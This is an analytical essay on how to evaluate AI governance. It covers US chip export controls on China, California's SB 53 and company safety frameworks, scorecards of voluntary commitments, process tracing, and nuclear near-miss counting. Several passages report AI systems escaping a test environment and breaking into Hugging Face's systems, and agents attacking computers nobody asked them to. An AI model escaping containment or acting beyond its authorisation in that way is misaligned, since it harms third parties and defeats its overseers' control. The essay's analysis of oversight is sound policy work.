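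The evidence is better for chipmaking machines. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses short-wavelength light to print very fine circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. Miller reports in his AI Frontiers article that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have received its first one in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. Because there was only one seller, and the buyer and delivery date were known, it is hard to explain SMIC's lack of the machine any other way. Miller also claims that SMIC would otherwise be the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips by now. That is more speculative, because it depends on how well the company would have used its machines and how much the Chinese government would have spent.

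China may also not be using all the chips it has. Miller cites 2025 media reports that as many as 80% of China's AI chips might be idle, often in badly run data centres owned by state companies. Harithas argues that national totals matter less than whether one Chinese developer can gather enough chips in one place to match the largest American training runs, and he thought China could already do so in 2025. By November 2026 the comparison looked worse for China. One of its largest AI data centres, Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

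### How far behind the models are

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures the time between an American model first reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it.

Others measure the gap in percentages. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figures, and Caixin Global (2026) reports those from Stanford's AI Index. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, once on general ability and once, in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), on cybersecurity. These comparisons are relevant to China because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models.

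| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, Epoch index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Chinese and American models, Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6%, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year |
| Chinese and American models, Stanford | 2026 edition | 2.7% |
| Open-weight and closed models, Epoch index | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
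| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

SPAR (2026), a research programme, compared 447 models and found that the gap between American and Chinese models varied nearly fivefold depending on the measure. Developers also reported scores about five percentage points higher than independent testers found. This exaggeration was about the same for American and Chinese companies, so it should mostly cancel out when their models are compared.

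A gap in months can also shrink because the leading models are improving faster, even if the weaker side is no closer in capability. The four-month gap for open-weight models corresponds to eight points on the Epoch index, so the leading models were improving by about two points a month. At half that speed, the same eight points would have been an eight-month gap. Bogaart and colleagues report that progress has sped up since late 2024, so judging whether Chinese models are catching up also requires the gap in points.

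Miller concluded in 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. The steady seven-month gap in test scores could mean that the controls had no effect, but it could also mean that they kept China from catching up by 2025. Epoch AI's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it includes no data from before the first broad rule.

The early controls also had a loophole. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said it had trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, which complied with the October 2022 rule but matched the restricted H100 in performance. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month but took until October 2023 to ban the chip. If the department had acted faster, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which has 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. V3's success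 is therefore little evidence of what a tight control would have done.

The chip shortage may have affected how many people can use Chinese models more than how good the models are. After releasing its R1 model in early 2025, DeepSeek had to restrict outside developers' access to it, presumably because it lacked the chips to serve them all.

### The delays of November 2026

The rule of 19 November 2026 looks like a better test, because it took away something Chinese developers were using. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that chips rented abroad could have supplied about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Nvidia had also stopped shipping the H200 to China.

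Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone in China would have less advanced computing power and that the next versions of Tencent's models would probably take longer to train. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Z.AI missed its planned November release of its GLM-5.5 model, and one source said the new rule could push the release into 2027.

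Most of this is a forecast. The only delay that had already happened was Z.AI's missed date, and the source blamed that partly on OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. The rule could hardly have had much effect by then, since Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or lose access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Lau's statement deserves more weight than the anonymous ones because he made it publicly to investors, but any company that is running late has a reason to blame the US government.

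The rule also violates two assumptions behind difference-in-differences. Six days before it appeared, bankers said that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stopped, as Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. They were reacting to a smuggling investigation and the threat of new controls, so a comparison that starts on 19 November would miss part of the effect. After the rule, Asian data centres began offering their capacity to American customers instead. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 about four weeks later, according to The Business Times. If the rule makes computing cheaper for American developers, they are no longer an unaffected comparison group.

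Comparing Chinese developers with one another may work better. Suppose that, after February, the average time between releases grows from six months to eleven at companies that had trained mostly on rented chips, and from six months to eight at companies that had trained mostly in China. The estimated effect of losing rented chips is then three months. That estimate would probably be too low, because the first group would start competing for chips inside China and slow down the second. Researchers would also need to check that the first group had not depended more on distillation.

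### What people conclude from the same numbers

McGuire thinks the controls are working. In late 2025 the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and he expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. He calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce by itself in a single year until 2028 or 2029.

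Others think the controls push China to find substitutes for the restricted chips and to use computing power more efficiently. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued after DeepSeek's success that engineers short of computing power were innovating in ways that better-supplied American engineers were not. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted towards techniques that save computing power after the 2022 controls. But Beijing has been putting billions into its chip industry since 2014, as FDD notes, so only growth in that industry beyond its pre-2022 trend should count as a result of the controls.

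Export controls can push China to invest more in making chips and still leave it making fewer than it otherwise would, because they also block its access to the best chipmaking machines. Higher investment alone is therefore weak evidence that the controls backfired.

In a separate article that draws on one by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, Brookings argues that the controls matter only if very powerful AI is near, because market share may be worth more to the United States than a temporary lead if progress levels off. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, helps show why timing matters. It estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030 under two American policies.

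| American policy | China struggles to expand chip production | China expands it successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Sell China access through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls look better in both columns, but if China expands production successfully only because of them, the right comparison is between the top left and bottom right cells, where the American lead is the same. In that case the controls would not have increased that lead by 2030, though they would still have increased it earlier. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the 2027 lead from six times to twelve. Someone who expects decisive advances in 2027 should therefore value the controls much more than someone who expects those advances in 2035.

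If the controls work, Chinese developers should go longer between model releases after February 2027, most of all those that relied on rented chips. If the controls mainly speed up China's switch to domestic chips, its output of finished AI chips should rise above its earlier trend, and Chinese companies should keep ordering domestic chips even when Washington allows American ones. Neither finding would be strong evidence about whether very powerful AI is near. That depends on how much further AI improves with each increase in computing power, and how far AI systems can speed up the research that produces their successors.

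### Money and other causes of the gap

Any estimate also has to account for causes other than chips, such as American companies having far more money to spend. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion, according to Stanford figures reported by Caixin Global, and McGuire estimates that American cloud companies spend seven times as much on data centres as their Chinese competitors.

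Adjusting for differences in spending is hard because the controls may themselves reduce spending. McGuire argues that Chinese companies spend little mainly because they can't get the chips. If he is right, a researcher who compares only companies with equal budgets misses part of the controls' effect. But if the companies spend little mainly for other reasons, a researcher who ignores budgets attributes to the controls an effect of low spending. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave McGuire's view some support in 2024, when he said that chip bans were the company's problem and that money never had been. Alibaba's capital spending is some evidence against it, since it rose by 60% in the third quarter of 2026, to about $7.6 billion, with the controls still in place.

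Defences against distillation are another cause, and they have tightened at about the same time as the chip rules. The Chinese government's own decisions are also a cause. China has at times refused to import American chips that the US allowed it to buy, which McGuire thinks was a negotiating tactic. A low count of American chips in China can therefore reflect Chinese policy as well as American policy.

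### Costs at home and the Cold War record

Controls also affect the companies that can no longer sell to China. The think tank ITIF (2025) argues that cutting American companies off from the whole Chinese market does more harm than the problem it is meant to solve. Jin and colleagues note that licensing requirements on the H20 left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock.

A 2024 study of many firms by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and his colleagues provides firmer evidence. They examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not cover. Together they lost about $130 billion in stock market value, and their bank borrowing, profits and employment fell. The researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost trade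 with partners at home or in friendly countries. The study covers export controls in general, so it doesn't show how large the losses from AI chip rules are.

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of computers, machine tools and other technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which lasted from 1949 to 1994. Soviet computers fell years behind Western ones. But the Soviet Union also had a planned economy that made poor use of new technology, and in the late 1960s its officials decided to copy an IBM design instead of developing their own. Historians, like analysts of China, have difficulty isolating the effect of the controls because they can't observe what would have happened without them.

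The best-known leak also shows how hard it is to assign blame. In 1987 the public learned that a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian company Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union equipment for shaping quieter submarine propellers. American politicians were furious, but Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the equipment arrived, partly because spies had told Moscow how easily the US Navy could hear its submarines. A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated in 1987 that the controls had cost the American economy about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985.

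Brookings cites work by James Lewis of CSIS showing that poorly designed controls often backfired. This is a useful warning, but we can't tell from a collection of failures how often controls fail. AI chips also become outdated sooner than the goods that CoCom restricted, so leaks of chips do less lasting damage. An AI chip smuggled in 2023 was well behind the best ones in 2026, while a machine for making propellers could serve a shipyard for decades. Leaks of chipmaking machines are closer to the Soviet case.

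### Would a slower China mean less harm?

Most assessments stop once they have decided whether the controls slowed China down. For a policy meant to lower risk, one more step remains.

Export controls might reduce risk by slowing Chinese AI, which would give American developers more time for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wants the US government to cooperate with China on safety while keeping the export controls. Suppose an American developer has a dangerous model that needs twelve months of safety work, but will not let a Chinese rival overtake it. It could finish that work with a twelve-month lead, but would have to stop five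 months short with a seven-month lead.

Slowing Chinese AI could also delay the spread of dangerous abilities. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If such models lag further behind closed ones, software companies have more time to find and repair the same weaknesses first.

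Export controls may leave the risk unchanged, because the lead they create may be short and developers may not use it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI capabilities spread so quickly that an advantage disappears within months. He is arguing against dropping safety rules to win a race, but his point applies here. If a dangerous ability reaches everyone half a year later and nobody has prepared, the harm is only postponed. American models can also cause harm. In Amodei's own main example of a dangerous incident, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack, and slower Chinese development would not have prevented it.

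Controls might even raise the risk. They may make an agreement on safety harder to reach, and China's government dismissed Amodei's proposal as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A developer that is short of chips and trying to catch up may also cut its safety testing first. And if Jin and colleagues are right that the controls encourage open models, the controls may have increased the number of capable systems that anyone can download, which can't be withdrawn once released.

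The evidence for these dangers is mixed. The controls have not ruled out cooperation, since the US and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Chinese policy also favoured open-source software well before 2022, so the controls can explain only part of the turn towards open models.

The argument for lower risk seems the strongest of the three, but only if American developers use the extra time for safety. Amodei's statement that the time would be well spent is not enough evidence, because Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and so he has a commercial interest in the controls. An evaluator could check whether American developers test their models for longer, or hold them back more often, as their lead grows. The argument fails if the lead grows and they release models just as quickly as before.

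## Compliance records and case studies: did a rule change what companies did?

To explain why a particular company ran an extra test or held back a model, an evaluator needs the company's own record of what it promised, what it published, and what it did and when. Chip counts and test scores aren't enough, because they describe a whole country's industry. Researchers use company records to score many companies against one list of duties, or to try to reconstruct the causes of a single decision.

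### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, turns promises that companies wrote for themselves into legal duties. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it.

The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets its danger thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it handles the risks of using its models internally. The company chooses its own policy on each. For instance, it must describe its approach to outside assessors but does not have to hire any.

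| Duty of a large developer | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | The framework, apart from redactions |
| Publish a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | The summary |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months | Nothing |
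| Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | The statement, but seldom the facts behind it |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation, and give them an anonymous internal channel | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |

The law also requires reports of serious incidents. Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking these publishing and reporting rules, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in the top tier, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

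The whistleblower terms protect employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who works on training software and happens to see an alarming test result would probably not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

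Calling the protection an illusion seems too strong. If a covered employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. SB 53 also leaves California's general whistleblower law in place, and that law protects other employees who report a violation. The engineer mainly lacks protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, which is a serious gap when companies write most of their own rules.

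### The first year

When California passed SB 53, the Legislature found that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice among major developers. If every large developer published one in 2026, that would therefore be little evidence of the law's effect. The law made a bigger change by requiring companies to follow the frameworks they published.

The main reviews of autumn 2026 support this design. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* in November, with contributors from GovAI and several other institutions. The report treats the law as a way to produce evidence. It lists choices California still faces, such as which companies to cover and how detailed frameworks should be, and says the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right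 starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Both reports give reasons to expect the law to be useful, but evidence about what companies have done has come largely from a dispute between OpenAI and the Midas Project, a small nonprofit watchdog.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute that began in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model that OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on high-risk models, against behaviour such as deceiving the developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI answered that they applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it said this one could not. It admitted that its wording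 was "ambiguous" and that it had only proxies, not a definitive test, for that kind of independence.

In May, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the safety reports for the next three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI said that it was confident it complied with SB 53 and that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach.

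Anyone can check online whether the tiers are there, which counts in the law's favour. A company that breaks a published promise can now be fined, whereas before 2026 it faced mostly embarrassment. But as Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said of the companies to Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." The February dispute was about what the company's own text meant, and the September dispute was partly about which of its texts counts.

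A company that must follow its own written framework has a reason to promise less or to word its promises vaguely. An evaluator could test for this by counting the sentences in each framework that commit the company to a specific action under a specific condition, before and after the law took effect in January 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause. The company gave other reasons, and the timing is only weak evidence that the law caused the change, but the count should include changes like this one.

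California has acted against OpenAI, though perhaps not because of SB 53. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Attorney General Rob Bonta nevertheless opened a formal investigation and then issued a subpoena, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

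California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Press accounts, including Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026), emphasise the public nuisance claim, which rests on a doctrine centuries older than SB 53. It would be a mistake to credit the new law for the lawsuit unless the complaint depends on a document that the law forced OpenAI to produce.

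Before the law took effect, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that it has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This criticism has held up well. The Midas Project's complaints reached the public this way, after the nonprofit compared documents and a magazine reported the result.

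*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists one new California law that provides for state-approved auditors and another that will require AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires developers to be audited. In September, Governor Newsom told state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory verification.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Researchers have scored an earlier set of promises much more systematically. Sixteen companies eventually signed the voluntary commitments that the White House first obtained in July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside testers or pays people who report flaws in its AI systems. A company earned a point if documents it had published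 by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator, but press reports and leaks did not count.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. If each scorer awarded points about as often as the team did in the final scores, they would have agreed on roughly 50% by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.51. That is far better than the 0.16 for the two codings of sanctions, but the scores still depended a good deal on judgement. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

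| Group or company | Score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies, average | 53% |
| OpenAI (highest) | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13% |
| The seven that signed in July 2023, average | 69% |
| The eight that signed in September 2023, average | 45% |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. Their average score for this commitment is 17% in the study's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. The difference comes from Palantir, which has no points for weight security in the text but all three in the detailed table. Those three points, out of a possible 48, shift the average by six percentage points, so small differences between such averages do not mean much.

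The commitments have remained in place since then, but they are still voluntary. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the companies' promises. The signatories had said they would keep to them until regulation covering the same issues came into force. SB 53 now covers some of those issues, including public reports on a model's risks, but it has no rules on watermarks for AI-generated images. A signatory could therefore argue that only its promises on the issues SB 53 covers have lapsed.

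The September 2026 accord repeats the exercise with fewer companies and adds outside auditors. The auditors address what Wang and colleagues considered the main flaw of the 2023 commitments, that nobody had arranged to monitor them.

### How a good score can mislead

Some points in the study were very easy to earn. All sixteen companies earned one for belonging to a forum on AI safety, because they had all joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. They also each earned one for describing what their models can do, which they would have done anyway for marketing.

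Companies received other points without doing anything. Four of the 30 indicators concern watermarks and similar labels for images and sound. Half of the companies made no models that produce images or sound, and they received all four points. This added 13 percentage points to their scores, as much as Apple's entire score. A company with 11 points, including these four, would fall from 37% to 27% if the researchers left out the indicators that did not apply to it.

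A company can also lose points for not disclosing work it does. It may protect its model weights well but say little about how, since a detailed description would help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they are right that companies could disclose more than they do. Still, a zero in their table means that they didn't find enough public evidence of a practice, and the company may follow it anyway.

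The most important limit of compliance records is that they don't show whether a promise changed what a company did. Suppose a promise lists ten practices. Company A already follows eight of them, and after signing it describes all eight on its website. Company B follows two, adds four more and publishes only three of the six. If the score counts published practices, A gets 80% and B gets 30%, although only B changed its practices.

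The White House study has this problem in its design. Part of its search for evidence covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, but the first companies signed only in July. A company could therefore earn a point for something it did that spring, before any company had signed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because the commitments matched how they already worked. They recommend that companies report within six months what they did differently because of a commitment. Scorers could also record when each practice began and give separate totals for old, new and undated practices.

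A company that follows its framework exactly may still not be reducing the hazard. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, treats a framework as a measuring instrument that turns test results into an estimate of danger. A framework is reliable if different people who apply it to the same model get the same answer, and valid if that answer is correct. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was a failure of reliability, because two readers of the same framework disagreed about whether the model needed extra safeguards.

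Failures of validity are harder to notice. Kasirzadeh points out that testers may be less inventive than attackers, and that several models that each stay below a threshold could exceed it when combined. She was writing about Anthropic's first framework, which the company has since replaced, but both problems can arise under other frameworks. People who score compliance take the framework's own tests as given, so their scores can't reveal either problem.

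### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders can now see more than companies publish. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

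OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all test or study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

People with this kind of access should be able to check much that a scorer working from public documents cannot. They can find out whether a test took place, whether the published summary matches the internal results, and whether a safeguard is switched on. They may also learn from old files or long-serving colleagues when a practice began, which would distinguish company A from company B.

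How much evaluators can verify depends on the terms they work under. An evaluator who can review only the test results for new models can't tell from them why managers postponed a release. Narrow redactions are a smaller problem, but a reader can't tell whether a missing passage was a trade secret or the main finding. A company could largely solve this by letting evaluators state publicly whether a redaction changed their conclusions.

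The comparison with bank examiners also makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. Examiners have legal authority to enter a bank, whereas SB 53 gives METR no right to enter Anthropic. And the companies that invite evaluators may be the ones with the least to hide.

Anthropic made its announcement 16 days after signing the White House accord, which provides for outside auditors. Those two dates alone don't show that the accord led to the announcement, because giving outsiders this much access probably takes longer than 16 days to negotiate. If the talks began in the summer, the accord can at most have sped them up. A researcher coding this case would need to find out when the talks started before crediting the accord.

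### Process tracing

Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case against documents, timing and testimony. The researcher lists the rival explanations, works out what evidence each would have left in the record, and looks for it. Some evidence proves much more than other evidence, and in the 1990s the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the most useful kinds of test.

A hoop test is one that a claim must pass to remain plausible. For example, if a law caused a company to add a safeguard, the company must have known that the law existed or was likely before it decided to add the safeguard. A claim that fails the test is almost certainly wrong, but passing does little to confirm it because many false claims would also pass.

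A smoking-gun test, by contrast, nearly proves a claim that passes it but barely weakens one that fails. A memo from the time that reads "we would skip this test if the law did not require it" would be enough to pass, because a company would be unlikely to write that if the law had made no difference. But most companies that changed their behaviour because of a law will never have written such a memo.

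Bayes' rule shows the difference. Suppose a researcher starts at 50% confidence that a law caused a decision. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| | Hoop test | Smoking-gun test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the evidence if the law caused the decision | 95% | 20% |
| Chance of finding it if the law did not | 60% | 1% |
| Confidence after finding it | 61% | 95% |
| Confidence after looking and not finding it | 11% | 45% |

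Pape's method for sanctions uses both tests. He requires the threat or sanction to come before the concession, which is a hoop test. He also looks for what the target's leaders said at the time, which is close to a smoking-gun test. Such statements are better evidence than later ones, because people who explain a decision afterwards know how it turned out and who is asking.

A timing test of an AI law should use the date when a company began to expect the rule, since companies often act before a rule takes effect.

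OpenAI told Forlini that its Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company's practices "align with specific regulatory requirements", which is strong evidence that regulation caused the company to write it. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed in 2025, names all four, but the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 does not mention manipulation. The EU code therefore probably influenced the framework at least as much as SB 53 did, and crediting California alone would overstate the state's influence.

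The missing risk tiers suggest that the effect on practice was even smaller. The public record so far shows that regulation produced a document, but gives little sign that the document changed how OpenAI assessed its next three releases.

### Why did OpenAI rewrite its safety rules?

The aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in is a harder case. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported three things OpenAI did in the following weeks. It disclosed the break-in itself. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or testing, and by 24 August it was rewriting its own safety rules.

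The disclosure is the easiest to explain, at least in part. SB 53 did not require it, so the claim that the law's reporting duty caused it fails a hoop test, unless OpenAI's lawyers misread the law. Publicity is a more likely cause, because Hugging Face could have told the story first and a company usually looks better when it reports its own failure.

OpenAI may have had several motives for requesting a stronger law. It may have concluded that the law had a dangerous gap. It also had a commercial reason, because an amended law would bind its competitors too. Or it may have expected legislators to act anyway and wanted to influence the wording. It proposed defining the incidents to monitor for narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

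The rewriting of the safety rules matters most because it could change what OpenAI does with its next model. There are at least five explanations, and more than one may be true.

| Possible cause | Does it survive the hoop test? | What would nearly prove it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as it stood | Yes, narrowly; the law did not cover the break-in, but it makes companies review their frameworks and follow them | Legal advice from July or August that the old rules put OpenAI in breach |
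| Fear of a lawsuit or a stricter law | Yes; Bonta announced a formal investigation in August | A memo that sets the deadline for the rewrite by the investigation |
| Publicity | Yes; the rewrite was under way within weeks of the news | Messages that order the rewrite in response to press coverage |
| Customers | Yes; businesses that give AI agents access to their systems have reason to worry about a break-in | A large customer's demand for new rules before it renewed a contract |
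| The break-in itself | Yes; OpenAI knew that its safeguards had failed | An order to start rewriting from before the news became public |

All five explanations remain possible, as one would expect when the disclosure, the press coverage and the investigation fall within a few weeks of one another. Constantin writes that the company was rewriting the rules because of the incident. That is plausible, but "the incident" includes both what the engineers learned and what the newspapers printed. If the engineers would have fixed the rules without the publicity, new disclosure laws would add little, but if publicity forced the change, a law requiring companies to disclose such incidents could be very valuable.

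Based on the public record, a careful coder should rule out the reporting duty as the reason for the disclosure and mark the cause as indeterminate.

The dated instruction that began the rewrite would settle the question if read alongside the last draft of the rules from before July. If that draft already contained the new provisions, OpenAI had decided on them earlier, and none of the five explanations is right. An instruction given between the discovery and the disclosure would suggest that the break-in itself prompted the rewrite. A later one that mentioned the attorney general would suggest that fear of the law did.

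Official explanations would be weaker evidence. SB 53 requires a company to justify any material change to its published framework, but the company writes that justification for the public. Even in internal memos, people who expect a subpoena choose their words carefully. Work orders, budget requests and calendar entries are more trustworthy because people don't write them to explain their motives. Bonta's lawyers may obtain such records in the lawsuit. OpenAI's embedded evaluators could also look for them, if their agreed scope covers how the company makes decisions as well as how it tests models.

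Comparing OpenAI with other companies provides a partial check in the meantime. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-outs within days of OpenAI's, under the same Californian law. If they tightened their rules just as quickly without a formal investigation by the attorney general, then OpenAI probably didn't need to fear one to do the same. If only OpenAI tightened its rules that quickly, it becomes more likely that the attorney general was the reason, though OpenAI's break-in also came first and drew the most attention.

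## Incident and near-miss counts: what they show and what they hide

A company's records may show that a law made it run an extra test, but not whether fewer things went wrong as a result. Catastrophes are so rare that even ten years without one is hardly any evidence that a policy works. Regulators in some other fields therefore count smaller events and estimate how close each one came to disaster.

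In March 2011, the tsunami that led to three meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant also struck Fukushima Daini, a few miles down the coast. Daini lost much of its cooling, but its workers restored it in time to prevent a meltdown. In a count of meltdowns, Daini scores zero, the same as a plant on the other side of the country. But Daini had a near miss, an event that could have led to serious harm but did not. Engineers learned a good deal from it.

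Small events are informative because a large accident usually requires several failures at once. Suppose a dangerous situation arises 100 times a year, and three independent safeguards each fail one time in ten. The first safeguard fails about ten times a year and the first two fail together about once a year, but all three fail together only about once in ten years. Someone who records partial failures therefore has data within months. But small events are evidence about a large accident only if they are steps towards it, so a fall in the number of rude chatbot replies is no evidence about the risk from biological weapons.

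### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979. Its staff review inspection reports and the event reports that nuclear plants must file, looking for events that could have severely damaged a reactor's core if other things had also gone wrong. They then calculate the probability of that damage by matching the failures that occurred to accident sequences in a risk model (NRC 1999). An event is a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million.

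Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power while one of its two emergency generators is broken. The core is in danger only if the other generator also fails, which happens one time in 50, and the operators can't restore power in time, which happens one time in 20. The event's score is 1/50 × 1/20, or one in 1,000.

The NRC also scores faults in equipment that wasn't needed at the time, based on how much they raised the probability of core damage. Suppose the same generator was out of order for a month, but the outside power stayed on. If the chance of losing that power in any month is one in 400, the fault raised the probability of core damage from 0.05 in a million to 2.5 in a million. That increase of 2.45 in a million makes the month count as a precursor, even though the generator was never needed.

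Most reports turn out to matter little. Plant operators submitted 165 event reports for 2024, and the NRC's staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24, according to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives a total of 63,005 events and conditions for 1969 to 2005, of which 262 were precursors. The last column of the table is the number of precursors in each row multiplied by the lowest probability in that row.

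| Probability of core damage | Precursors | Expected core damage, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 in 10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 21 | 0.021 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 140 | 0.014 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 71 | 0.0007 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 25 | 0.00003 |

On these minimum figures, three events, including the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, account for 84% of the total risk, while the 236 smallest account for 4%. If plants had halved the number of precursors by having fewer small ones, the total risk would hardly have changed.

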